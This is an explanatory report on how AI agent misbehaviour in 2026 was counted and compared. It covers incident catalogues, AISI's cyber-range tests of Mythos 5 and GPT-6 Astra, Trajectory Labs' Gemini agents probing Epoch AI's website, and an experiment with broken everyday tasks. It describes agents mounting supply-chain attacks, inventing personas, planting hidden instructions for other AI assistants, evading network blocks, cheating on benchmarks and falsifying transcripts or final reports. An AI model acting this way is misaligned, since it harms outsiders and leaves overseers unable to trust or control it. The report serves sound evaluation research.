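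The largest figure by far comes from unnamed sources. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which relies on a report by Axios, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes that independent evaluators would consider problematic. Many of these are not public, and most are not known to have caused harm.

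The figure is plausible if each episode is one run, because laboratories run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and 2 per cent of a million runs is 20,000. But dividing Manifold's 59 incidents by that figure would not give the share that companies disclose, because Manifold counts harmful incidents, each of which may cover hundreds of runs.

### Correcting for growing attention

A rise in reported incidents may only mean that more people are looking for them. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, tried to correct for this. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, and studied posts on X, formerly Twitter, in which people had shared conversations with AI systems. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.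 They worked in four stages:

1. A keyword search for posts with a screenshot or a link to a conversation returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that scheming or related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, and 895 posts scored 5 or more.
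4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

They excluded experiments and tests, so the incidents should all come from real use. There were 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many.

The researchers compared this rise with two measures of attention. Posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and posts reacting negatively to AI grew by a factor of 1.3. Incidents nearly tripled as a share of the screened posts, so a general increase in talk about AI misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

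However, neither measure shows how many agents were at work. If people used agents three times as much in March as in October, the remaining increase could have occurred without any change in how often each agent misbehaved. This is plausible, since companies released several popular agent products during those months. Users may also have become better at recording misbehaviour. On the other hand, the correction could be too strong, because real incidents prompt some of the posts it divides by.

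Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether models became more inclined to scheme, because they do not know how many interactions gave a model the opportunity.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which tracks AI incidents through the news, makes a similar correction and gets a different result. Incidents have been receiving more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The two results are compatible, since the OECD's monitor covers every kind of AI harm and the share would also fall if other AI news grew faster. Counts also depend heavily on the unit used. For example, the monitor has a single entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for the Centre's entire study.

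The total of 698 incidents is less reliable than the increase, because 516 of them scored exactly 5, the lowest score that qualified. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30.

The researchers checked the judge on 52 posts that two human reviewers had also scored. Agreement was 0.77 between the judge and the reviewers' combined view, and 0.70 between the two reviewers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An average of two opinions is usually less erratic than either one and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the judge was better than a person.

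Fifty-two posts are also too few to show whether the judge was accurate enough for such rare cases. Only about one in 200 screened posts scored 5. If the judge wrongly gave that score to one in 400 irrelevant posts, about half of the 895 would be false positives. Some screenshots may also be fake, although the researchers instructed the judge to mark down suspicious ones.

Knowing the number of opportunities isn't always enough to compare models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of evading monitoring in 1.9 per cent of the coding sessions it covers, but the figures for individual models can't be reliably compared because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

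### What catalogues are good for

A single well-documented case can prove that a behaviour occurs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe their best examples as "proofs of existence", which answer the objection that AI systems deceive people only in contrived experiments. In one, an agent that had lost its access to a chat service took over another agent's account to keep posting. In another, an agent failed to start a more capable model that its user had asked for, then pretended to be that model for seven hours. Such cases are useful even without a denominator, but they still need good evidence. The researchers admit that the most harmful incidents they found, such as deleted databases, may have been ordinary mistakes.

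Catalogues also show the range of forms misbehaviour can take, which helps testers decide what to look for. One agent in METR's catalogue accidentally saw the correct answer to a task, then made its own estimate less precise so that the result would not look suspicious. Few testers would have thought to check for that. Choosing the most interesting cases helps here, because 18 varied examples are more useful than 100 similar ones.

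The range still depends on where the compilers look. The Centre's study contains no cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because people using AI for ordinary work aren't testing it. The X users in the study are also disproportionately technology professionals, so coding agents are probably overrepresented in the list.

Safeguards must be able to handle at least the worst case in a catalogue, because agents have already done it. The highest score in the Centre's study was 8, for an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

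In five of METR's 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. METR also warned that companies might have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. In July, agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their own transcripts.

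## Can running the same test on several models show which behaves worse?

Readers can't rank models from published incidents, because they rarely know how many runs produced them. A shared test solves that part of the problem because one evaluator gives every model the same tasks, counts every run and searches every transcript in the same way. AISI ran several such tests in 2026. The July test was too small, and its runs too interdependent, to establish that one model behaved worse than another. Later tests were large enough, but their ranking holds only for the kind of behaviour tested, and OpenAI's own test put two of the same models in the opposite order.

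### AISI's test in July 2026

AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges from 25 to 28 July, for a total of 122 runs. It wanted to compare an existing range with a new one, not to compare how the models behaved. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 looked for a way into the range from outside it. It found a public software project that it apparently thought was connected with the task, and tried to add malicious code to it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target uses. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It also sent harmful messages and files to real people and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.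 After someone publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and used a second account to vouch for the code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which this activity covers 34.5 hours.

The maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it, but in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They then reviewed all the runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found no real-world harm.

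All 19 unsanctioned actions came from two of the seven models:

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs affected | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |

AISI gives the number of runs for both models and says Sol's two actions came from one run. Ten runs were affected in total, so the other nine must have been Mythos 5's. The interval is the range of true rates that fit the count, assuming the runs are independent.

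Per run, Mythos 5 went out of scope about seven times as often as Sol. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check whether chance could produce such a gap. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave and the ten affected runs fell at random among their 78 runs, a split at least as unlikely as nine to one would occur about 2 per cent of the time (p = 0.02). Researchers conventionally call anything below 5 per cent statistically significant, so a headline could say that Mythos 5 behaves significantly worse than Sol.

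### Why the p-value is misleading

Fisher's test treats each run as independent, but these runs influenced one another. Some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them, so one agent's decision can affect the results of several runs.

Statisticians call this clustering. Its effect on the July result depends on how many of the nine Mythos 5 runs merely continued what an earlier agent had begun. If such runs don't count as separate cases, the p-value rises quickly:

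| Mythos 5 runs that only continued earlier activity | Separate cases, Mythos 5 and Sol | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 and 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 7 and 1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 5 and 1 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 3 and 1 | 0.62 |

Two such runs are enough to take the result above the usual threshold. Counting actions instead of runs makes the mistake worse. Someone who treated all 19 actions as independent would get a p-value of about 0.002 and conclude that the evidence was overwhelming, even though one agent took most of them.

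The runs also differed in ways unrelated to the model. In some of them, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. If Mythos 5 received the faulty prompt more often than Sol, that could explain part of the gap. The choice of range could also explain part of it, unless AISI split each model's runs evenly between the two ranges.

The comparison between Mythos 5 and Sol also became interesting only after AISI had seen the results. Seven models form 21 pairs, and the most striking difference among them will often look significant by luck. The strictest correction multiplies the p-value of 0.02 by 21, which gives about 0.4. That is too harsh, because most of the pairs had too few runs to show anything, but the uncorrected 0.02 is too generous. AISI also stopped every run when it discovered the attack, so the behaviour it was counting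 caused the test to end.

The July test therefore shows that Mythos 5 can mount such an attack unprompted. It also gives some reason to suspect that Mythos 5 does so more often than Sol, but it doesn't establish that difference, and AISI did not claim that it does. AISI wrote that it had seen a few events under very specific conditions and could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

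### What zero cases can show

If Sol's one affected run had gone differently, Sol would have had no unsanctioned actions in 35 runs, but its true rate could still be above zero. A model that takes unsanctioned actions in 8.2 per cent of runs has a 91.8 per cent chance of avoiding them in any one run. Its chance of avoiding them in all 35 is 0.918 to the power of 35, which is about 0.05, or one in 20.

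The highest rate that is still compatible with no cases in n runs, by this standard, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a test finds no cases in n runs, and n is more than about 30, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the upper confidence limit on the true rate. The rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per cent after no cases in 100 runs, or about 0.6 per cent after no cases in 500.

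The other five models in the July test took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, an average of just under nine each. A model with no cases in nine runs could have a true rate of up to 28 per cent, which is higher than the 21 per cent AISI observed for Mythos 5. The July test is therefore weak evidence that these five models behave better than Mythos 5.

### The September test of GPT-6 Astra

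AISI then designed a test specifically to measure this behaviour, and used it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how it worked:

1. A language model wrote 100 scenarios. In each, an agent has a difficult hacking exercise with a specified target, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident.
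2. Most scenarios open with a summary of the failed attempts, as if the agent had already been working for a long time.
3. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulates the network, the websites and the people, so the agent never touches anything real.
4. AISI runs each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns and the cyber classifiers off.
5. Model judges record how far the agent went, from researching an outside software project to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

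Astra reached the last stage in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 figure comes from fewer scenarios. A complete set would be 500 runs per model, but 6.3 per cent of 500 is 31.5, so a few runs are presumably missing.

These runs are clustered too, because five runs of one scenario will tend to end alike. However, the clusters are now known in advance, so a standard formula can allow for them:

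effective number of runs = runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, the 500 runs are equivalent to 167 independent ones, and in the worst case, when ρ is 1, to only 100. Even then, the intervals would not overlap, at roughly 20 to 39 per cent for Astra and 2 to 13 per cent for Sol. Chance therefore can't explain the difference between the two models on these scenarios.

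The design also removes other faults of the July test. Each run has its own simulated internet, so agents in different runs can't leave anything for one another. The models face the same scenarios, and AISI planned the comparison before it saw the results.

Two agents that start in the same scenario can still soon face different circumstances, because the model that simulates the internet generates its replies as it goes along. Astra also wrote much more often than Sol that its surroundings were fake, which may have affected its behaviour. The scenarios came from a prompt with guidance on what was likely to bring out attacks on outsiders, so 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often Astra makes them in security tests generally.

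The identical test setup also affected the models differently. AISI looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing. Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of those runs. There was no operator, so the software answered every question with a standard message telling the agent to use its best judgement. Astra treated this message as permission in 44 per cent of the runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the automatic reply could not encourage them. A human operator who answered "no" might have considerably lowered the rate at which Astra went out of scope without changing Sol's.

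### Eight models on the same scenarios

AISI later extended the test to more models, including Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When an agent did not go through with an attack, they also examined its written reasoning to find out why.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
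|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
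| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

This is much better evidence than the July test that Mythos 5 is more prone than Sol to this kind of attack. The gap between 60 and 7 per cent would be clear even if each scenario counted only once. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Sol are too close to rank the two models.

But AISI built the scenarios from recent incidents, and Mythos 5's attack in July was one of the main ones. A model is likely to do badly on a test that resembles its own worst known failure. Scenarios based on a failure first seen in Sol might have produced a smaller gap or a different ranking.

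The table doesn't support ranking the two companies. Anthropic's models have both the highest rate and one of the two rates of zero, so an average for each company would mostly reflect which models AISI happened to include.

### When lack of ability looks like restraint

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 stopped, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly that it had met, or would meet, a practical obstacle, so its zero may reflect limited ability rather than restraint.

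The measured rate combines two things:

measured rate = share of runs in which the agent tries × share of attempts that reach the counted stage

Suppose that two models each try to attack an outsider in 40 per cent of runs. The more capable model gets far enough for the test to count the attack in 75 per cent of its attempts, and the weaker one in 15 per cent. Their measured rates would be 30 and 6 per cent, even though they try equally often. Those rates are almost exactly AISI's September figures for Astra and Sol.

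Astra is certainly the more capable of the two. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed in a later AISI test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted way in. Sol failed every time. Capability also affected the results of the September test. Souly and colleagues found that runs often ended with the agent stuck on a check meant to keep out automated accounts, or unable to get an email address, so they treat their rates as lower bounds.

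The reasons in the table suggest that ability only partly explains Sol's result, because Sol mainly stopped on grounds of scope or harm. These reasons are weaker evidence than the rates because many transcripts contained a mixture of reasons, some were hard to interpret, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour.

A better check is to remove the obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues did something close to this when they replayed the July incident in simulation. They started each model at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, with a working account already in place. GPT-5.5, which had never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, now often continued the attack, but Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's zero in the scenarios is therefore weak evidence that it was unwilling to attack, while Opus 5.5's is stronger evidence because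 it still didn't attack when doing so was easier.

The replay doesn't measure willingness alone, because it starts the model partway through a plan, and continuing may be easier than starting. It also counted preparations for an attack, a looser standard than trying to deliver the code. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which almost never completed an attack in the scenarios, often continued this one.

More capable models don't always have higher rates. The rate rose with capability from GPT-5.5 to Sol to Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Anthropic's later models had much lower rates than Mythos 5, though they also suspected more often that AISI was testing their conduct. To compare willingness, an evaluator should include some scenarios in which going out of scope takes almost no skill, and report them separately from the hard ones.

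### Equal settings and unequal effort

Models tested with the same settings can still get different numbers of chances to misbehave. The 200-turn limit in AISI's test applied to the simulating model's turns rather than the agent's. Among runs that used the whole allowance, the median number of agent turns ranged from 146 for Astra to 196 for Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 had about a third more turns than Astra. That difference is far too small to explain a rate nearly twice as high, but it could matter when models' rates are closer.

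The limit on text length affected Opus 4.8 much more. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, in this case a million tokens, and Opus 4.8 wrote such long reasoning that it reached this limit in 153 of its 200 runs. Opus 5 reached it in only 6 of 500 runs, and most other models never did. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27 per cent of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in 8 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues think that longer runs could have raised these rates, so Opus 4.8 may behave worse than its position just above Sol in the table suggests.

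Evaluators also have to decide what to hold equal when they compare models. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed in more than half of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in fewer than half, so the older model would have looked much less capable.

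Longer runs also give an agent more time to go out of scope. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in each hour, it will go out of scope in about 10 per cent of ten-hour runs and 33 per cent of 40-hour runs. A slow model can therefore have a higher rate per run than a faster model with the same rate per hour. Stopping every run after the same number of hours would remove this difference, but it would also stop the slower model before it reached the later stages of the task, where it may be more likely to leave the scope.

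No single budget gives a neutral comparison, but an evaluator can at least publish the rates at several budgets to show whether one model's rate stays higher than another's at all of them. If the ranking reverses when the budget doubles, it mainly reflects the choice of budget.

### How scoring rules change the order

Two evaluators can rank models differently even from identical runs, because they score cheating differently. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A model with a 40-hour time horizon would be far ahead of Sol on the lowest figure and far behind it on the other two.

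In an invented example, two models each attempt 100 tasks. Model A solves 60 honestly, cheats on 5 and fails 35. Model B solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20.

| Treatment of cheated tasks | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as solved | 65% | 80% | B |
| Leave them out | 63% | 71% | B |
| Count them as failed | 60% | 50% | A |

Leaving out cheated tasks favours Model B if it cheats mostly on tasks it could not have solved honestly, because this removes its likely failures and leaves the easier tasks. Counting cheated tasks as failures can understate B's ability, because it might have solved some of them honestly. The last row is the most useful for a buyer who wants honest work, provided the number of cheated tasks appears beside it.

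Misbehaviour scores depend on similar choices. All eight models in AISI's extended test frequently researched an outside project, so counting this harmless first step as misbehaviour would hide most of the differences between them. Counting only runs that reach AISI's final stage separates the models much better, but it leaves out an agent that creates a fake identity and then gets stuck. Publishing the rate for every stage, as AISI did, lets readers apply their own threshold.

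Different tests can also give one model very different rates. A week before its July incident, AISI published results on cheating in its hacking tests, where it counted any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's model did worse here, though Mythos Preview is not the model involved in the incident. Sol's rate is also about four times its share of affected runs in the July test, but one case in 35 runs is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 15 per cent.

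OpenAI and AISI reached opposite results for Sol and Astra. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a new test, based on lessons from the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model goes beyond the permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards of the released product, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. In AISI's test, Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's.

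Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the outside findings, which OpenAI did describe in the system card. The criticism is fair, since someone who read only the announcement would think the matter more settled than it was. But AISI's result does not refute OpenAI's, because the two tests present different temptations. OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid the kind of failure that the Hugging Face attack exposed without removing a tendency to attack outside software projects.

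Astra can therefore behave better or worse than Sol, depending on the situation. Averaging the two results would not show which model behaves worse overall, because that depends on how often each situation arises, which neither test measures.

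## How much of the behaviour does the test set-up produce?

Test designers choose the task, the instructions, the internet connection, the filters and the length of each run. These choices strongly affect how often agents go out of scope, so the designers partly determine the results. The choices can't fully explain the behaviour, though, because different models have behaved very differently under the same conditions.

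Four tests from 2026 combined the suspected causes in different ways. OpenAI ran the first and AISI the next two. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, ran the fourth on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| | OpenAI, July | AISI, July | AISI, September | Trajectory Labs, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the task impossible? | Some tasks were | Some agents wrongly believed so | Hard, with a record of failed attempts | Yes, always |
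| Internet access | Closed, but agents got out | Open | Simulated | Open at first |
| Filters | Off | Off | Off | The model's built-in protections were on |
| Contact between agents | Through a shared software store | Through public messages | None | Through a shared software cache |

Agents went out of scope in all four tests. The agents in AISI's September test had no contact with one another, so the behaviour doesn't require contact. It may also occur with filters in place, if Google's built-in protections are comparable to cyber classifiers. The table can't show much more, because the tests used different models and differed in several conditions at once.

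### Tests that set out to provoke misbehaviour

The two July tests were designed to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would attack outsiders. The September and October tests deliberately put a temptation in front of agents to see how they would respond.

A test built to provoke a behaviour can measure how often it occurs under that particular temptation, because the evaluator checks for it in every run. When the behaviour appears in a capability test, it shows that the behaviour can arise without anyone trying to provoke it. Capability tests are a worse source of rates, however, because evaluators often start counting only after something has gone wrong.

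Such behaviour also appears in tests unrelated to hacking. On Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page, volunteers report that, while running public benchmarks, Grok 4.5 and several models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu tried to get past registration and bot checks on the US Environmental Protection Agency's website. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

The two kinds of test overlap in practice, because a capability test can contain an unplanned temptation. AISI's misconfigured prompts led some agents to think a task had no legitimate solution, although AISI had not set out to study what agents do in that situation.

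### Impossible tasks

An honest agent has to fail the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, so cheating is the only way to score on them.

Impossible tasks also inflate a rate averaged over the whole benchmark. If s is the share of tasks that are impossible, then:

average cheating rate = s × rate on impossible tasks + (1 − s) × rate on solvable tasks

Suppose that a model cheats on 2 per cent of the solvable tasks and 40 per cent of the impossible ones:

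| Share of tasks that are impossible | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 21.0% |

The model behaves the same way in every row, so two evaluators could report 5.8 and 13.4 per cent for it without either making a mistake. They can avoid this problem by reporting solvable and impossible tasks separately. Impossible tasks also make misconduct easier to measure, because any pass proves cheating and the evaluator doesn't need a model judge to find it. However, someone first has to establish which tasks are impossible.

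A task can also be solvable for one model but too hard for another. Suppose that a strong model can solve 80 of 100 tasks and a weak one 30, and that each cheats on a fifth of the tasks it can't solve. The strong model will cheat four times and the weak one 14 times, although they respond to failure in the same way. Weak models are also less able to cheat, which has the opposite effect of making them look better than they are.

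Gray Swan's ten runs with the model Beam allow a small comparison between solvable and impossible tasks. Beam went out of scope only when the task had no permitted solution. However, if the missing solution made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

### What happens when ordinary tasks break

A much larger experiment kept the task the same and varied the obstacle. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday requests, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a researcher's web page. In one version, everything worked. In the other, the file was missing, the website returned an error, or the agent lacked permission to read what it needed. Both versions used harmless instructions and involved no attacker.

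A model judge checked the transcripts for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour, including searches of unrelated files, false claims about results and attempts to gain higher access rights. It found at least one case of medium or high severity in 1,297 (65 per cent) of 2,000 runs with an error. In 406 successful runs without an error, it found one such case.

The judge's mistakes can't explain a gap that large. In 82 per cent of 150 runs, a second judge from another developer agreed with it about whether the agent had misbehaved. The comparison somewhat understates misbehaviour in runs without errors, because all 406 of those runs were successful, and an agent that fails for some other reason may be more likely to misbehave. But even if agents really misbehaved in 10 per cent of runs without errors, the errors would have raised that share more than sixfold.

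The 65 per cent is not a hacking rate. Sending the owner of a website an unrequested email to ask for a missing file counts as unauthorised outreach, and many people would consider that only a nuisance. The type of error also made an enormous difference, as the following totals for GPT-5 show. They add up the counts that Jha and colleagues give for four different agent programs:

| Error | Runs | Unsafe behaviours | Average per run |
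|---|---|---|---|
| Web page lacks the requested details | 72 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Script needs software that doesn't exist | 72 | 6 | 0.1 |
| Web page is missing | 480 | 464 | 1.0 |
| Local file is missing | 72 | 132 | 1.8 |
| Website limits the number of requests | 72 | 141 | 2.0 |
| Agent lacks permission to read a file | 72 | 151 | 2.1 |
| File requires administrator rights | 72 | 210 | 2.9 |

The first two errors also prevented the agent from doing what the user wanted but produced hardly any unsafe behaviour, so an obstacle alone is not enough to cause it. Agents behaved worst when access rules blocked them from a file and they had a way around those rules. In the permission scenario, for example, an agent could obtain administrator rights without a password. If this combination explains the unsafe behaviour, security tests are especially likely to produce it, because they are full of protected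 systems and give agents the tools to get past the protection. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

The program that connects the model to its tools also affected how often unauthorised outreach occurred. GPT-5 attempted the same tasks with each of the four programs, in 228 runs with errors per program. The judge found 111 cases of unauthorised outreach with HAL Generalist Agent, 55 with OpenAI's Codex, 16 with Magentic-One and 10 with Claw Code. Someone who ran one model in HAL and another in Claw Code could easily mistake an effect of the software for a difference between the models.

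The main experiment covered six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. A small pilot added Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Neither included GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Five of the 13 behaviours became more common with each more capable GPT model, which is a reason to expect worse from the newer ones. But Anthropic's latest models did much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's test, so the trend may not continue.

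### The test that reached Epoch AI's website

Trajectory Labs tested whether Gemini agents would take unauthorised actions when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs repeatedly instructed the agents not to stop and never to give up. It did not tell them to break into anything or impersonate anyone.

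The behaviour continued as the conditions changed:

- **20 October.** About 40 agents probed Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and records of FrontierMath evaluations. Epoch noticed and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity by reading transcripts and contacted Epoch the next morning.
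- **23 October.** The two organisations had moved the test to a local copy of the site. Some agents recognised that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory Labs blocked their route, and then blocked it more strictly, but agents got round both measures.
- **From 26 October.** Epoch agreed to further experiments, knowing that the agents would have internet access. They sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy and again tried to break in and impersonate people.

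In a separate set of runs, the agents had no network connection. They tried to disable a fake control that appeared to be blocking the connection, and succeeded in all three runs that finished.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified Gemini, but Epoch has not independently verified which models were involved.

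The number of agents is also uncertain. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the researchers used 80 agents and ten non-existent problems. If all 80 were active on 20 October, half probed the site. But 80 may be the total for several days, so 50 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often Gemini misbehaves under these conditions.

The numbers of requests and messages are even less suitable for comparison, because Epoch's response became part of the test. The agents could write to somebody through Epoch's channel and query its decoy. Without these, they would probably have sent fewer messages and requests even if they had been just as willing to deceive people. Epoch, which owns the site, also consented to the third round and so accepted the risk. Its consent changes how we should judge Trajectory Labs' conduct, but is little help in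 judging the agents unless they knew about it.

The test shows that Gemini agents can do this with their built-in protections switched on. It doesn't show whether the impossible task, the order to persist or the two together caused the behaviour, because every agent faced both. A comparison group with the same problems but permission to stop would have helped.

Trajectory Labs admitted that it had begun without Epoch's consent and had relied on the built-in protections without adequately monitoring the tests itself. On 2 November it suspended all its misalignment tests until it had assessed the risks and added safeguards. It warned that the field still has no shared standards for running such tests safely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, the company now recommends strictly isolated environments for these tests, including those unrelated to hacking.

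### Open internet access

An open internet connection lets an agent find and actually attack real targets, but it doesn't seem to make most agents look for them. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in the test whose fictional target shared its name with a real website, the instructions also gave the simulated target's internal addresses. The agents stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful they tried to enter the real site.

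In all three Trajectory Labs runs without a network, agents tried to remove a barrier that they believed was keeping them offline. These runs show that closing the connection can prevent the harm without removing the behaviour. Three runs are too few to show how common the behaviour is, since a true rate of 37 per cent would still give the same result one time in 20.

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models. It says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, and it will now require a specific justification for giving agents internet access.

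### Filters and refusals

Evaluators often say a test had its "safeguards off", but this can mean two different changes. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that OpenAI made both when it ran ExploitGym, disabling its production classifiers and reducing the models' own refusals of hacking requests.

A classifier works from outside the model. Switching it off lets hacking commands through, but doesn't make the model try to attack a different target. Reducing refusals changes the model's behaviour directly. A model made less likely to refuse to attack a permitted target may also become less likely to refuse to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI made both changes in the same test, so we can't tell from the incident how much each contributed.

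Even a good cyber classifier might miss some of the behaviour in these tests, because a polite message from a fake employee may not look like a hacking request. To measure the filters' effect, an evaluator would have to run the same scenarios with and without them, and count both the attempts they blocked and the attacks that got through.

### Orders to persist and rules against going out of scope

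A safe agent that can't finish a task should normally stop and explain why, but an instruction never to give up removes that option. Jha and colleagues examined this in their pilot with Opus 4.8, where half of the 80 runs used a mode that made the agent continue until it reached its goal.

In one of those runs, the agent met a network block, stopped and recorded what it had found. The mode then prompted it to continue. The agent got round the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but left out the saved instructions. The model, the task and the block had not changed, so the prompt is the obvious explanation for why the agent went further. But this is only one run, and the agent might have tried again for some other reason.

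Training can have a similar effect to an instruction. The research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. That share alone does not show that persistence had an effect, because OpenAI has not published how many runs each model had. If 95 per cent of all runs used that model, we would expect the same share even if persistence made no difference.

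The opposite remedy is to prohibit the behaviour clearly. AISI says it did not do so in July because models with alignment training had not previously seemed to need such instructions. Adding them would be easy and would at least remove the excuse that nobody had ruled out the behaviour.

There are reasons to doubt that they would be enough. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they had no permission. Anthropic later tried to redirect Mythos 5 during an attack like the one the model had carried out in AISI's test. The Associated Press reports that the company told the model it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers, but found it "very difficult to shift" once the attack had begun.

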